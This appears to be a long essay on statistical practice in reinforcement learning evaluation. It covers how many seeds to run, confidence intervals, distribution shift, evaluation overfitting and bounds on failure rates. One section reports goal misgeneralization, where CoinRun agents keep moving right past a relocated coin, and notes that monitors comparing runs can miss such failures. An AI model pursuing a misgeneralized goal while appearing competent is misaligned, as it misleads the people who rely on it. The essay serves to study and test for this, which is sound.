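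The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for safety because it drops the lowest quarter of scores, which may include the training runs that produced dangerous policies. For costs, the worst runs are in the highest quarter, which it also drops. An algorithm that fails badly in one run out of five could have the same interquartile mean as one that does only slightly worse in those runs.

### Checking intervals against 334,000 runs

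Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were much more pessimistic about small numbers of runs. They ran eight standard algorithms in 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each combination of algorithm and environment was run about 334,000 times, enough to treat the results as the true distribution of scores. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true value.

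Weighting the environments equally is simple, but a researcher can favour an algorithm by including more of the environments that suit it. Adversarial weighting guards against this by treating the choice as a game in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks the weights that make those algorithms look worst. The game's solution sets the weights, so no algorithm can come first merely because the weighting suited it.

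Jordan and colleagues give inconsistent minimums for equal weighting. In the text, they call for more than 100 runs per combination, but in the caption of the relevant plot they give 50. The caption lists a minimum of 100 for the version in which only the environment weights are adversarial, and 10 for the version in which the choice of baseline algorithm for scaling the scores is adversarial too. Their general advice not to rely on bootstrap intervals below 100 runs is best read as a cautious rule that covers every weighting they tried.

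With the minimum of 10 runs, the intervals contain the true value because they are very wide, so they rarely show which algorithm is better. Even at 100 runs, the average width was 0.150 with equal weighting and 0.183 with adversarial weighting, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, though it took fewer when the algorithms were far apart or the experiment included more environments.

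### Why the recommendations differ

A minimum of five to ten runs and a minimum of 100 look contradictory, but the two studies asked different things of their intervals.

| | 26 Atari games (2021) | 14 small environments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary score | Interquartile mean recommended | Mean |
| Weight of each task | Equal | Equal or adversarial |
| Scale | Fixed by random and human play | Relative to the other algorithms |
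| What has to be right | The interval for one algorithm | The intervals for all eight algorithms at once |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | None in the coverage check | Error rate divided by 112 |
| Suggested minimum runs per task | 5 to 10 | 100 |

The number of runs needed depends partly on the summary score, because a mean includes every extreme result, and a small sample may easily contain too many of these or none. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean partly because they argue that anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably on each problem needs a measure that includes the worst scores. Their argument is persuasive for safety, even though a mean is harder to estimate from a few runs.

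Adversarial weights add uncertainty because the researcher estimates them from the same runs as the scores. Scaling each score by another algorithm's performance adds uncertainty too. The algorithms also had no settings for the user to tune, and some drew their learning step size at random, which probably made their scores vary more than those of the tuned Atari algorithms.

Multiple comparisons raise the standard further. If eight independent intervals each have 95% coverage, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 34%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Jordan and colleagues found that dividing by the eight algorithms left too many failures in small samples, so they divided by 8 × 14 = 112. Each interval then has a nominal confidence level of about 99.96%, and with 10,000 resamples its ends depend on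 the two or three most extreme ones. A handful of runs gives a poor estimate of those extremes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends a correction for papers that compare many algorithms on many benchmarks.

Ten runs per task are defensible for a paper that reports one algorithm's typical score over a few dozen tasks. A paper that ranks eight algorithms, or makes a separate claim about each task, needs far more. Neither study supports the common practice of using three to five runs on a single task.

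### Seed counts for returns and costs

For CRAX, their work on safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight algorithms 20 times on the easiest level of each task. They measured half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, and averaged it over algorithms, tasks, and both reward and cost. The average was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks.

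The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on three harder tasks. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest task, because training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy.

On two tasks, Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the spread grew when the other 17 were added. A reader could not tell this from the three-run interval alone. Researchers who follow the common plan of adding runs only when an interval looks wide would therefore have stopped too early on these tasks.

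The closer the mean cost is to the cost limit, which is 25 in CRAX, the narrower the interval has to be. Suppose that five runs give a half-width of 22%. If the mean cost is 12, the interval runs from about 9 to 15, well below the limit. If the mean cost is 23, it runs from about 18 to 28, and the algorithm may well exceed the limit on average. A half-width of 5% would be narrow enough to tell whether it does, but at the usual √*n* rate that would take nearly 100 runs.

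A claim that an algorithm reliably produces safe policies is harder to support than a claim about its mean cost, because reliability depends on the proportion of training runs that succeed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, to estimate the probability that a new training run will learn to reach the second phase of a task. When all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval is 92.9% to 100%. With the same formula, the lower limit is 72% for ten successes out of ten and 44% for three out of three.

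The number of seeds a paper needs depends on how large the difference between algorithms is and how much the runs vary. Three runs may be enough to show that one algorithm learns a task and another never does, if the difference is huge and the runs vary little. Detecting a gain of two points on a noisy task may take 100 runs.

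## What does a confidence interval over seeds leave out?

Suppose a researcher trains a walking policy 100 times, tests every policy on the same nine stretches of ground, and reports a very narrow confidence interval. The interval gives a precise estimate of the algorithm's average score on those nine stretches, but little indication of its score on a tenth stretch, because the calculation resampled only the runs, not the ground.

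The target population of a claim is the set of runs, contexts or episodes that the claim covers. A confidence interval is evidence about a target population only if it is calculated from a random sample of that population. Most intervals in reinforcement learning papers measure variation across training runs only, so their target population is future runs of the same algorithm in the same contexts.

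Agarwal and colleagues recommend an interval of this kind, computed by resampling runs separately within each game. In an appendix, they also resampled the games, a set of 55 from Atari, to estimate how an algorithm would score on a different set. The intervals became much wider because scores vary so much between games. Even the wider intervals are only a rough guide to new games, since nobody drew the 55 at random from a larger collection.

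### Variation between runs and between episodes

Scores vary between training runs and between episodes of a single trained policy. An average with an error bar can hide which of the two is responsible for the variation. *Let's Play Again* trained three algorithms ten times each on five Atari games, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

On Breakout, one algorithm had a mean score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but single games covered nearly the whole range of scores available on the first level. If the standard error pools all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game is about 100 points. In another example, all ten policies had much the same spread of scores. Someone who sampled only a few games from each would have seen ten different averages and could easily have attributed the differences to the training seeds.

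On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters when the researchers combined all ten policies, which suggested differences between runs. On Q\*bert, by contrast, the scores from a single policy's games formed two clusters. The mean score on Q\*bert was 2,425, which was among the scores that the policies got least often.

Running more episodes gives a better estimate of a policy's average return but doesn't make the policy more consistent. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) measured consistency by running each policy for 256 episodes and taking the median distance from its median return. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, with noise added to its actions, this distance was about 119 for policies trained with SAC and below 1 for policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. The more consistent policies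 appeared to have lower average returns. The noise had the same distribution in training and testing, so these figures describe consistency under familiar conditions.

Flageat and colleagues recommend ranking policies by a "lower confidence bound", the average return minus a chosen multiple of this spread. This score penalizes inconsistent policies. Unlike the lower end of a confidence interval, it does not tend to rise as the number of test episodes grows.

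### The variance of an average score

The total uncertainty in an average score depends on how many runs, contexts and episodes the experiment includes. Suppose that R training runs produce R policies, and that each policy plays E episodes in each of C contexts. One simple model treats the score in any episode as the overall average plus four independent random parts:

- A run effect, because some policies are better everywhere.
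- A context effect, because some contexts are harder for every policy.
- An interaction, because a particular policy may suit a particular context.
- Episode noise, such as a lucky start.

If σ² with a label stands for the variance of each part, the variance of the average score is

σ<sub>run</sub>²/R + σ<sub>context</sub>²/C + σ<sub>interaction</sub>²/(RC) + σ<sub>episode</sub>²/(RCE).

Each part of the error shrinks only with more separate draws of that part. Ten runs give only ten draws of the run effect, so testing each policy on more episodes doesn't reduce the error from that effect.

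If the standard deviations are 5 points for runs, 12 for contexts, 4 for the interaction and 20 for episodes, then ten runs, nine contexts and 20 episodes per run-context pair give variance terms of 2.5, 16, 0.18 and 0.22. They add up to 18.9, so the standard error is 4.35 and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 8.5 points, on each side.

If the claim concerns only these nine contexts, their difficulty is part of what the researcher wants to measure, so the context term drops out. The half-width is then 3.3. The same 1,800 episodes can support at least four different intervals:

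| What the claim covers | What counts as random | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| These ten policies in these nine contexts | Episodes | 0.9 |
| New training runs in these nine contexts | Runs, interaction, episodes | 3.3 |
| These ten policies in new contexts | Contexts, interaction, episodes | 7.9 |
| New training runs in new contexts | All four | 8.5 |

The half-width is 8.8 for the average of just one of these policies over new contexts, which is closer to what a robot's owner needs.

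Increasing the number of runs from ten to 100 reduces the half-width for new runs in new contexts only from 8.5 to 7.9. No number of runs can bring it below 7.8 while the test covers only nine contexts. Spreading the original 1,800 episodes over 90 contexts, with two episodes for each pair of run and context, reduces it to 4.1 without any extra training. When contexts differ this much, a researcher who can easily generate new contexts should test on many of them before adding more training runs.

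These figures apply when the researcher already knows the standard deviations. If the researcher has to estimate them from the same experiment, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.2, and the half-width rises from 8.5 to nearly 10.

Counting every pair of policy and context as an independent score would be pseudoreplication. In this example, it would give 90 scores and a half-width of 3.0, about a third of the correct value for new runs in new contexts. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark in which each training run produces one policy for many tasks, avoids this by treating trained policies as the statistical units. The tasks stay fixed, so its intervals belong in the second row of the table.

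Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) state a still narrower target population unusually clearly in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. They tested six released robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into actions. They ran each test in full with three seeds, keeping the model's weights and the set of test configurations fixed. The seeds controlled the simulator's random events, the order of the tasks and, where relevant, the sampling of actions. Wang and colleagues state that the resulting deviations measure only replay variation and should not be used as confidence intervals for new configurations or new training runs, so these deviations belong with the first row.

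Comparing two policies takes less data than estimating one policy's score, provided both policies face the same contexts. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, tests every policy in a comparison under the same conditions, seeds and starting states, and attributes differences in score to the policy rather than to the sampling of tests. This is only partly right, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty that affects both policies equally but not the interaction between policy and context. If one policy handles dim light better and the other handles a moved camera better, the winner still depends on which conditions the test happens to include.

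### Resampling runs and contexts together

The bootstrap can also cover new runs and new contexts at once. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method for any table of results whose rows and columns are both samples. For reinforcement learning, the steps are:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each training run and a column for each context.
2. Resample the rows, as in the ordinary bootstrap.
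3. Do the same for the columns, independently.
4. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. If the draw includes one run twice and one context three times, their shared cell counts six times.
5. Repeat, and build the interval from these averages in the usual way.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to language models, with training seeds as rows and test examples as columns. To separate claims about a training procedure from claims about a single trained model, they trained BERT 25 times. The originally released model did better than all 25 on one standard test and worse than all 25 on another. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but the result shows how poorly a single trained model can represent the procedure its users think they are studying.

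If the claim concerns one policy, there are no training runs to resample, so contexts should be resampled instead, keeping all the episodes from each context together. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses (2026)*, which studies agents built from language models, resamples whole tasks because repeated attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment.

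Joint resampling works poorly with few contexts. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) shows that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid as the sample grows without limit, but this does not guarantee that it works with three patients or nine floors. When C contexts are resampled, the estimated context variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the true value, so it is too low by a ninth with nine contexts and by a third with three.

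The estimate is also unstable. If context effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds of the value observed in nine contexts to almost twice that value. If none of the nine contexts has a slippery floor, no resample of them will include one.

The method can also overestimate the variance. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for this kind of table. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the bootstrap variance is about three times too high when rows and columns have no effects of their own and only the interaction varies. In the worked example, the overestimate would add less than one to a variance of 18.9, so having too few contexts is the bigger concern.

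Both the formula and the bootstrap assume that the contexts are a random sample. This is usually true of levels from a generator, but not of nine friction values that an engineer picked by hand. Hand-picked contexts are better treated as fixed, with a separate result and an interval over runs reported for each.

### A shift that more seeds cannot reveal

So far, the test contexts have come from the training distribution. If conditions change, the average return changes by

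b = J(π, p_test) − J(π, p_train).

An experiment on p_train estimates J(π, p_train). If we use its result to estimate J(π, p_test), the estimate has a bias of −b. This bias does not shrink as the experiment gets larger, and the variance formula has no term for it.

More data can make the interval a worse guide to performance after the shift. If the average return dropped by 10 points, the interval from the worked example, which has a half-width of 8.5, would still contain the new average about 37% of the time because it is so wide. With 100 runs and 90 contexts, the half-width would fall to 2.7, and the interval would almost never contain the new average.

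A better statistical method cannot solve this problem using training data alone. Imagine two worlds in which floors with friction of 0.4 or more behave identically, and suppose all training and testing so far has taken place on such floors. At a friction of 0.35, the trained robots earn a reward of 100 in World A but slip and earn 20 in World B. No method can determine from the existing data which world the robots are in.

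1. Every floor that the robots have walked on behaves identically in the two worlds, so any set of results is equally likely in both.
2. A method that turns results into an interval therefore produces the same intervals, with the same probabilities, in both worlds.
3. If the method has at least 95% coverage for the return at 0.35, its interval contains 100 at least 95% of the time in World A and 20 at least 95% of the time in World B.
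4. Since the intervals are the same in both worlds, at least 90% of them contain both numbers. Those intervals are at least 80 points wide.

This argument does not depend on the number of runs, so even a million training seeds would leave the interval just as wide. The same reasoning applies to any part of a single environment that training never reaches, such as a room behind a door that no policy has opened.

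To narrow the interval, we need either a test at 0.35 or knowledge that rules out one of the worlds. An engineer may have good physical reasons to think that a small drop in friction cannot lower the score by 80 points, and some theoretical bounds rely on a similar assumption that the shift is limited. These assumptions may well be sound, but the seeds provide no evidence for them.

Real policies that perform almost equally well under ordinary conditions can also differ greatly when conditions change. Two of the robot models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, OpenPI and FastWAM, succeeded in 96.52% and 96.55% of 6,000 ordinary episodes each. Wang and colleagues then changed the camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and object layout, without retraining either model. OpenPI's average success rate fell to 85.3% and FastWAM's to 70.7%. The deviations across seeds in the ordinary test were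 about 0.2 points for both models, and did not indicate that FastWAM's success rate would fall more than twice as far as OpenPI's.

### Choosing a policy with the test results

A test can also stop representing its target population because someone has used it to make choices. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, call this evaluation overfitting, which means doing well in a test without doing well in the target distribution. They argue that reinforcement learning is especially prone to it because researchers can usually practise on the test simulator as much as they like. In the extreme case, a designer could submit a program that already contains the best policy for the test environment and would beat every competitor that has to learn.

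Whiteson and colleagues propose choosing an algorithm's settings on one sample of environments and testing it on another. They tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each of three designs on 25 environments, then ran the best version of each design on 100 new ones. The environments randomly rescaled the agent's observations. The design that adapted to the scale clearly beat the one with a fixed range and roughly matched the one given the correct range in advance. With a single test environment, the ability to adapt would have looked useless, because the designer could have looked up the range.

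New training seeds can reveal overfitting too. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used automatic methods to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the designer fixes before training. On the pendulum task Acrobot, where lower reported scores are better, one method found settings that scored 70.6 with the seed used for tuning but averaged 341.3 with ten new seeds. Results varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 183, but the gap is still large.

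Tuning that method on five seeds instead of one did not help, and its test score was 465.1. Simple random search did better, scoring 136.8 on new seeds after tuning on one seed and 98.8 after tuning on three. Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and separate environment variations where the task has them. They also warn against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a competitor's score on fresh ones.

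Results depend on the environments used for tuning as well as on the seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that each chose hyperparameter settings on a subset of six environments and evaluated them on all six. Even with 100 seeds for choosing and 250 for evaluating, the conclusions varied noticeably less when the settings were chosen on three environments instead of two. As in the variance formula, more seeds could not make up for too few environments.

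Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the candidates are equally good. Suppose a researcher saves ten versions of a policy during training, all with the same true average score, and tests each with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. An ordinary confidence interval around that score does not correct for this inflation.

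The published scores for SUNRISE, an algorithm for Atari games, were the best of eight configurations, chosen separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to the baseline algorithm DER, varying only a dummy setting that did nothing. DER's scores rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over it.

A company can reasonably train ten policies and deploy the one that does best. But, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, "train ten and keep the best" is then the algorithm under study, and doing it once gives only one run of that algorithm. To estimate how well the chosen policy performs, the company needs to test it again on episodes and contexts not used to make the choice. It should also avoid choosing by the highest single score, which, as *Let's Play Again* notes, favours erratic policies.

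Shifted tests also need protection against selection bias. If a team tries 20 versions of a walking policy on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.35 and keeps the one that falls least, that policy's fall rate in the test will probably be lower than its true fall rate. Fresh episodes on new ground with the same friction can correct the estimate, but only for that friction.

Whiteson and colleagues describe a related risk. Designers who know the whole test distribution can fit their algorithms to it, and those algorithms may do worse in reality if the distribution only approximates the conditions in use. They propose that a third party keep the distribution secret, which they consider feasible for competitions but probably not for comparisons over many years. The public benchmark *Evo-DexBench* lists the five seeds that set its test conditions, which makes results easy to compare but also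 lets later designers tune on exactly those conditions. A safety claim would therefore need at least some conditions that the designers had never seen.

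## Can differences between training runs reveal how policies behave under shift?

Training more policies from different seeds can reveal how behavior under shift varies, but only if those policies are tested under shift. Suppose ten walking policies, each trained from a different seed, all score about 100 on floors with friction of 0.4 or more. At 0.35, six still score 100, but four slip and score 20. Those four use a gait that needs more grip, which made no difference to their scores in training. A researcher who had trained only one policy would have had a 60% chance of seeing no problem at 0.35.

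The best reason to train many seeds when studying distribution shift is that policies with equal training scores may have learned different rules. Only tests in a changed environment can reveal the difference.

### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their study still demonstrates the problem clearly, although it concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples rather than reward.

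One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. It is 0.25 if β = 0.5 and D = 4, but also if β = 0.35 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. Yet the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 36% with the second. The starting value of D can affect which pair the fitting program returns.

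Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model, and the training seed sets their starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet photos, on heavily altered versions of those photos, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos showing familiar objects in varied settings.

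| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks should differ by about half a point on ordinary photos and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photos was also little help in predicting accuracy on altered ones. For every kind of alteration, the confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero, so choosing the network with the best score on ordinary photos would not reliably have given a robust one.

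Averages can also hide differences between networks. In the ObjectNet row, the networks' accuracies were nearly equal, but two networks gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because networks that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways. It is still worth comparing what policies do as well as how they score, because two walkers that each fall on 5% of floors may fall on different floors.

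A larger spread also means that a comparison under shift needs more training runs. Detecting a one-point difference between two training methods on pixelated photos, with the usual 80% power, would take about 92 runs of each method. On ordinary photos, the spread between seeds would hardly matter. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises how much evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

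*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, attributes most of the increase in variation between training runs to distribution shift, although harder tests explain part of it. Across six training seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on familiar recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from outside the training data. Relative to the average error rate, the variation was 1.1% on easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

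### Choosing among seeds for a real robot

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer. Policies from different training seeds behaved quite differently, and some transferred to the real arm more reliably than others. In the peg task, some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real arm because it depended on precise timing and gripper behaviour.

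Yin and colleagues therefore train several policies, add random noise to their actions in simulation, and keep the one that succeeds most often. This is sensible because real motors don't follow commands exactly, and a policy that relies on perfect timing should succeed less often when its actions are noisy.

But the published evidence for it is thin. The paper reports that success under noise "correlates well with real-world performance", but gives no correlation coefficient, no number of seeds and no real-world results for the rejected policies. Its main hardware results cannot establish the correlation either, because they cover one final policy per task. That policy acts from camera images and learned by imitating a policy trained in simulation.

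| | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the camera policy in simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Success of the camera policy on the real arm | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Attempts on the real arm | 41 | 55 | 52 |

The drawer policy had the best score in simulation and the worst in reality, so ordinary simulator scores were a poor guide to transfer across these tasks. (The two rows may not be strictly comparable. A real attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, and just 22% of the peg attempts succeeded without a retry.)

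A proper check would run about ten policies on the real arm, including some that did badly under noise. The peg test took about 25 minutes, so testing ten policies would take roughly four hours of robot time. Training would take longer, since each camera policy needs about two days on one graphics processor. A correlation across ten policies would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and a success rate near 85% measured over 41 attempts has a standard error of 5.5 points, so only a strong relationship would show up clearly.

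For now, success under action noise is a reasonable way to choose between policies but weak evidence that the chosen one is safe. The chosen policy's score under noise is probably a little too high, because it was selected for having the best score of several. Action noise also does not test whether the policy copes with other disturbances, such as unfamiliar lighting or a peg that catches on the edge of the hole in a way the simulator gets wrong.

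### The moved coin

Different seeds led to different behaviour in the peg task, but in a well-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, they all led to the same mistake. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, so greater skill may make the consequences worse. For example, a robot that walks perfectly well to the wrong room has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that falls over on a slippery floor has lost its skill.

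In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds.

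Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels and compared their agent with a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and the program in 55.5%, because a player heading right often hits the coin by accident. Without the program for comparison, 59.1% would look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. They also show it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind it. (They scored the test differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages of the two studies are not comparable.)

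"Go to the wall at the end" would explain the agents' behaviour just as well as "move right". To distinguish the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

It can be hard to guess which rule an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some with one goal and others with two in succession, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

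Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices in these unfamiliar mazes to give every object a score for that agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and when the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change the result considerably. Rerunning a single training sequence with new seeds would not reveal this source of variation. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so their results cannot show how much the seed matters by comparison.

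### More varied training

The remedy for the CoinRun failure is to include training levels where the two rules lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested moving it in up to 11% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

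Other tasks need more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour in a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α in average return. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return may therefore end at that policy if α is no larger than ε.

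If α is 1%, for example, the policy could score 0.99 in training and fail almost everywhere after a shift that makes the informative levels common. A gap of 0.01 is easy to miss among ordinary differences between runs. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Whether it happens depends on what the algorithm tends to learn.

In three grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from zero to 10%. With domain randomization, policies pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. The researchers compared this with training that concentrates on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own:

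regret(π, *c*) = max<sub>π′</sub> J(π′, *c*) − J(π, *c*).

A policy that runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so regret-based training tends to repeat levels where this happens. The strongest version avoided the failure even when only one training level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level, which is rarely available in practice. When an estimate replaced this calculation, the method did worse than domain randomization in the most complex world. When α was zero, regret-based training helped only if it could create informative levels by editing existing ones.

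### When every run agrees

Disagreement between runs is useful evidence even when the best possible score is unknown. If two walkers trained by the same procedure score 100 and 20 at a friction of 0.35, the second walker's failure is avoidable, because the procedure can produce a better policy. The gap also shows that the training data did not determine how well a policy performs at that friction.

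Agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In CoinRun, training rewarded "reach the coin" and "move right" equally, so the data did not determine which one an agent would learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general terms that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. But the seeds may still all learn the same rule, because the network design and learning algorithm can favour it every time, as they apparently did in all ten CoinRun runs. A safety system that ran all ten agents side by side and raised an alarm when they disagreed would probably not have raised one as they passed the coin.

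A few runs can also miss a rare rule by chance. If one training run in ten learns a dangerous rule, a test needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that learns it. D'Amour and colleagues treat retraining with new seeds as a conservative check because it explores only some of the models that the procedure could return.

More runs reduce this sampling problem, but they cannot remove a flaw that all the runs share. Every run in a seed experiment uses the same reward, network design and training environment. If the simulator has only rigid ground, for example, no run will train on mud. D'Amour and colleagues call a flaw structural if the training data favour the wrong rule. In their example, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, classifiers trained with new seeds would be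 expected to have the same flaw.

Armstrong and colleagues searched for rival rules more directly, using their own proprietary algorithm. The algorithm used unlabelled images from 50 levels with a moved coin to produce two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person only had to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. The images came from the changed environment, so this result does not show that the method could have found the ambiguity from the original levels alone.

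## What evidence supports a claim that failures stay rare after a shift?

Suppose a robot walks on nine kinds of floor, all equally common. It never falls on eight of them, but on the ninth it falls in 9% of episodes. Its probability of falling is then 1% per episode overall and 9% on the worst floor. If a fall costs 50 and nothing else has a cost, its average cost is 0.5. A robot could fall in half of all episodes and still meet the average cost limit of 25 used in CRAX.

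A claim that failures are rare has to define a failure and say whether the failure probability is an average over conditions or the highest value in a stated set of them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. Both criteria are needed because a policy can avoid safety violations by ending the episode early, and it can also complete its task while exceeding the budget, as in the drawer test.

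GS and colleagues also calculated guaranteed minimums for the average return, but these were almost useless. One policy averaged 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, yet its guaranteed minimum was −278. The minimum was so low because the formula depends on the full range of possible returns, which was about 20,000 points wide here. Failure is recorded as either 0 or 1, so its probability is much easier to bound.

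### Zero failures in n episodes

Suppose a policy gets through *n* independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

A policy with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

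| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

CRAX and the drawer test both use 128 episodes, so even a perfect result in either would not rule out a failure probability as high as 2.3%. At that rate, a robot that completes 30 episodes a day would fail at least once on about half of all days. A single failure in the 128 episodes raises the upper bound from 2.3% to 3.7%.

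Testing alone soon becomes impractical for showing that a failure probability is very small. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which covers ordinary software, calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to bound the probability at one in a billion. A proof can reduce that number. If an engineer proves that a program never fails on 99% of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, only the other 1% needs testing, and 30 million runs without a failure on those inputs are enough. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for a neural network that controls a robot.

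The episodes also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that robot trials can be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously.

If a policy completes 128 episodes without a failure on each of nine floors, pooling all 1,152 episodes gives a bound of 0.26% on its average failure probability across the floors. The bound on the worst floor is still 2.3%, because the policy ran only 128 episodes on whichever floor is worst.

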